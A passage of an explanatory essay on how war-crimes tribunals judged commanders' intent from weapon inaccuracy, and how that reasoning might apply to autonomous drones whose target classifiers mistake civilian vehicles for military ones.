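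Milošević's conviction also suggests that commanders cannot protect themselves by using a weapon whose error nobody has measured properly. He had no figure showing that the bombs could hit a particular building, and his officer considered them hopelessly inaccurate. Firing them into a city anyway fits the tribunal's definition of recklessness. The Case Matrix Network, which compiles guidance on proving international crimes, lists using a weapon that is hard to guide accurately as possible evidence of intent to target civilians.

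These cases are a limited guide to how courts would judge a careful commander whose weapon performed worse than promised, because neither Martić nor Milošević was one. The British officers who expected 0.74 per cent of their M85 bomblets to fail were relying on their own state's test figure and would have had a much better defence, at least until reports of duds reached them. So would a commander who kept a weapon within the limits of its legal review. A commander who merely accepted a risk might be convicted under the Yugoslavia tribunal's rules but acquitted under the International Criminal Court's stricter test of knowledge.

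Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, warns in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that commanders and courts increasingly apply the law in different ways. Commanders use it to guide decisions with the information they have, while outside reviewers often work backwards from the damage. He adds that civilian casualties alone do not prove an attack was unlawful. A known error rate can help to close this gap, because the commander could have read it before the attack and the court can read it afterwards, but only if somebody measured the rate in similar conditions. The 200 m standard lacked such a measurement.

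### A precise strike on the wrong vehicle

None of these judges considered a classifier, so applying their reasoning to one is an inference. In Gotovina's case, the distance between where a shell landed and a target was evidence of intent because shells scatter. A drone that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle misses its aimpoint by perhaps a metre, and the nearest real armoured vehicle may be 5 km away. Neither distance shows whether the commander meant to attack civilians.

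A court could go badly wrong if it applied the reasoning about Sarajevo's mortars to search drones. Under that reasoning, when an accurate weapon hits a civilian bus, its accuracy suggests that someone intended to hit the bus. A search drone's accuracy shows only that it attacked the object its software selected. To infer the commander's intent, the court would have to look at what the commander knew about the classifier, where the drones were sent and how they were configured.

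The closest equivalent to the 200 m dispute would be an argument about how many wrong strikes are too many. Suppose a classifier mistook 1 per cent of lorries for targets in its tests, and in one operation the drones using it examine 200 lorries and attack 12. At that error rate, we would expect about two attacks, and if the errors were independent, the chance of 12 or more would be about one in a million. A prosecutor might argue that so many mistakes could not be an accident.

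But a shared fault could explain all 12. If the classifier mistakes 60 per cent of lorries on churned ground for targets, as in the earlier hypothetical, 20 lorries in a muddy field would be enough to produce them. The operator might also have lowered the threshold for declaring a target, or the enemy might have deceived the software. A court that treated any rate above, say, 3 per cent as evidence of an unlawful attack would repeat the trial chamber's mistake unless tests in similar conditions supported that limit.

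To assess the number of wrong strikes, a court would also need to know how many vehicles the drones examined. Twelve mistakes would match the tested rate if the drones had examined 1,200 lorries, but would be six times that rate if they had examined only 200. Gotovina's judges had a similar problem, because they did not know where most of the shells had landed. A drone could record every vehicle it examined, including those it passed over, and send the record back before it destroyed itself. Without such a record, neither side could show whether the classifier had performed as expected.

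A commander can still be held responsible for civilian deaths when a classifier performs exactly as tested. If tests showed that it mistakes one bus in ten for an armoured vehicle, and the commander sent drones over a busy bus depot, a prosecutor could argue, much as in Martić's case, that the commander knew the error and chose a place where it would kill civilians. The case would be stronger if the first day's pictures showed burning buses and the commander launched more drones the next morning.

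The classifier's settings might be the best evidence of a commander's intent. If a commander raised the threshold after a mistaken strike, the aim was to prevent another. A commander who lowered it to catch more tanks, after reading how many more buses the drones would attack, would find it hard to claim that the extra deaths were an accident. Investigators could establish either fact from a log of the settings and the test report the commander received, without anyone explaining how the classifier recognises a tank.
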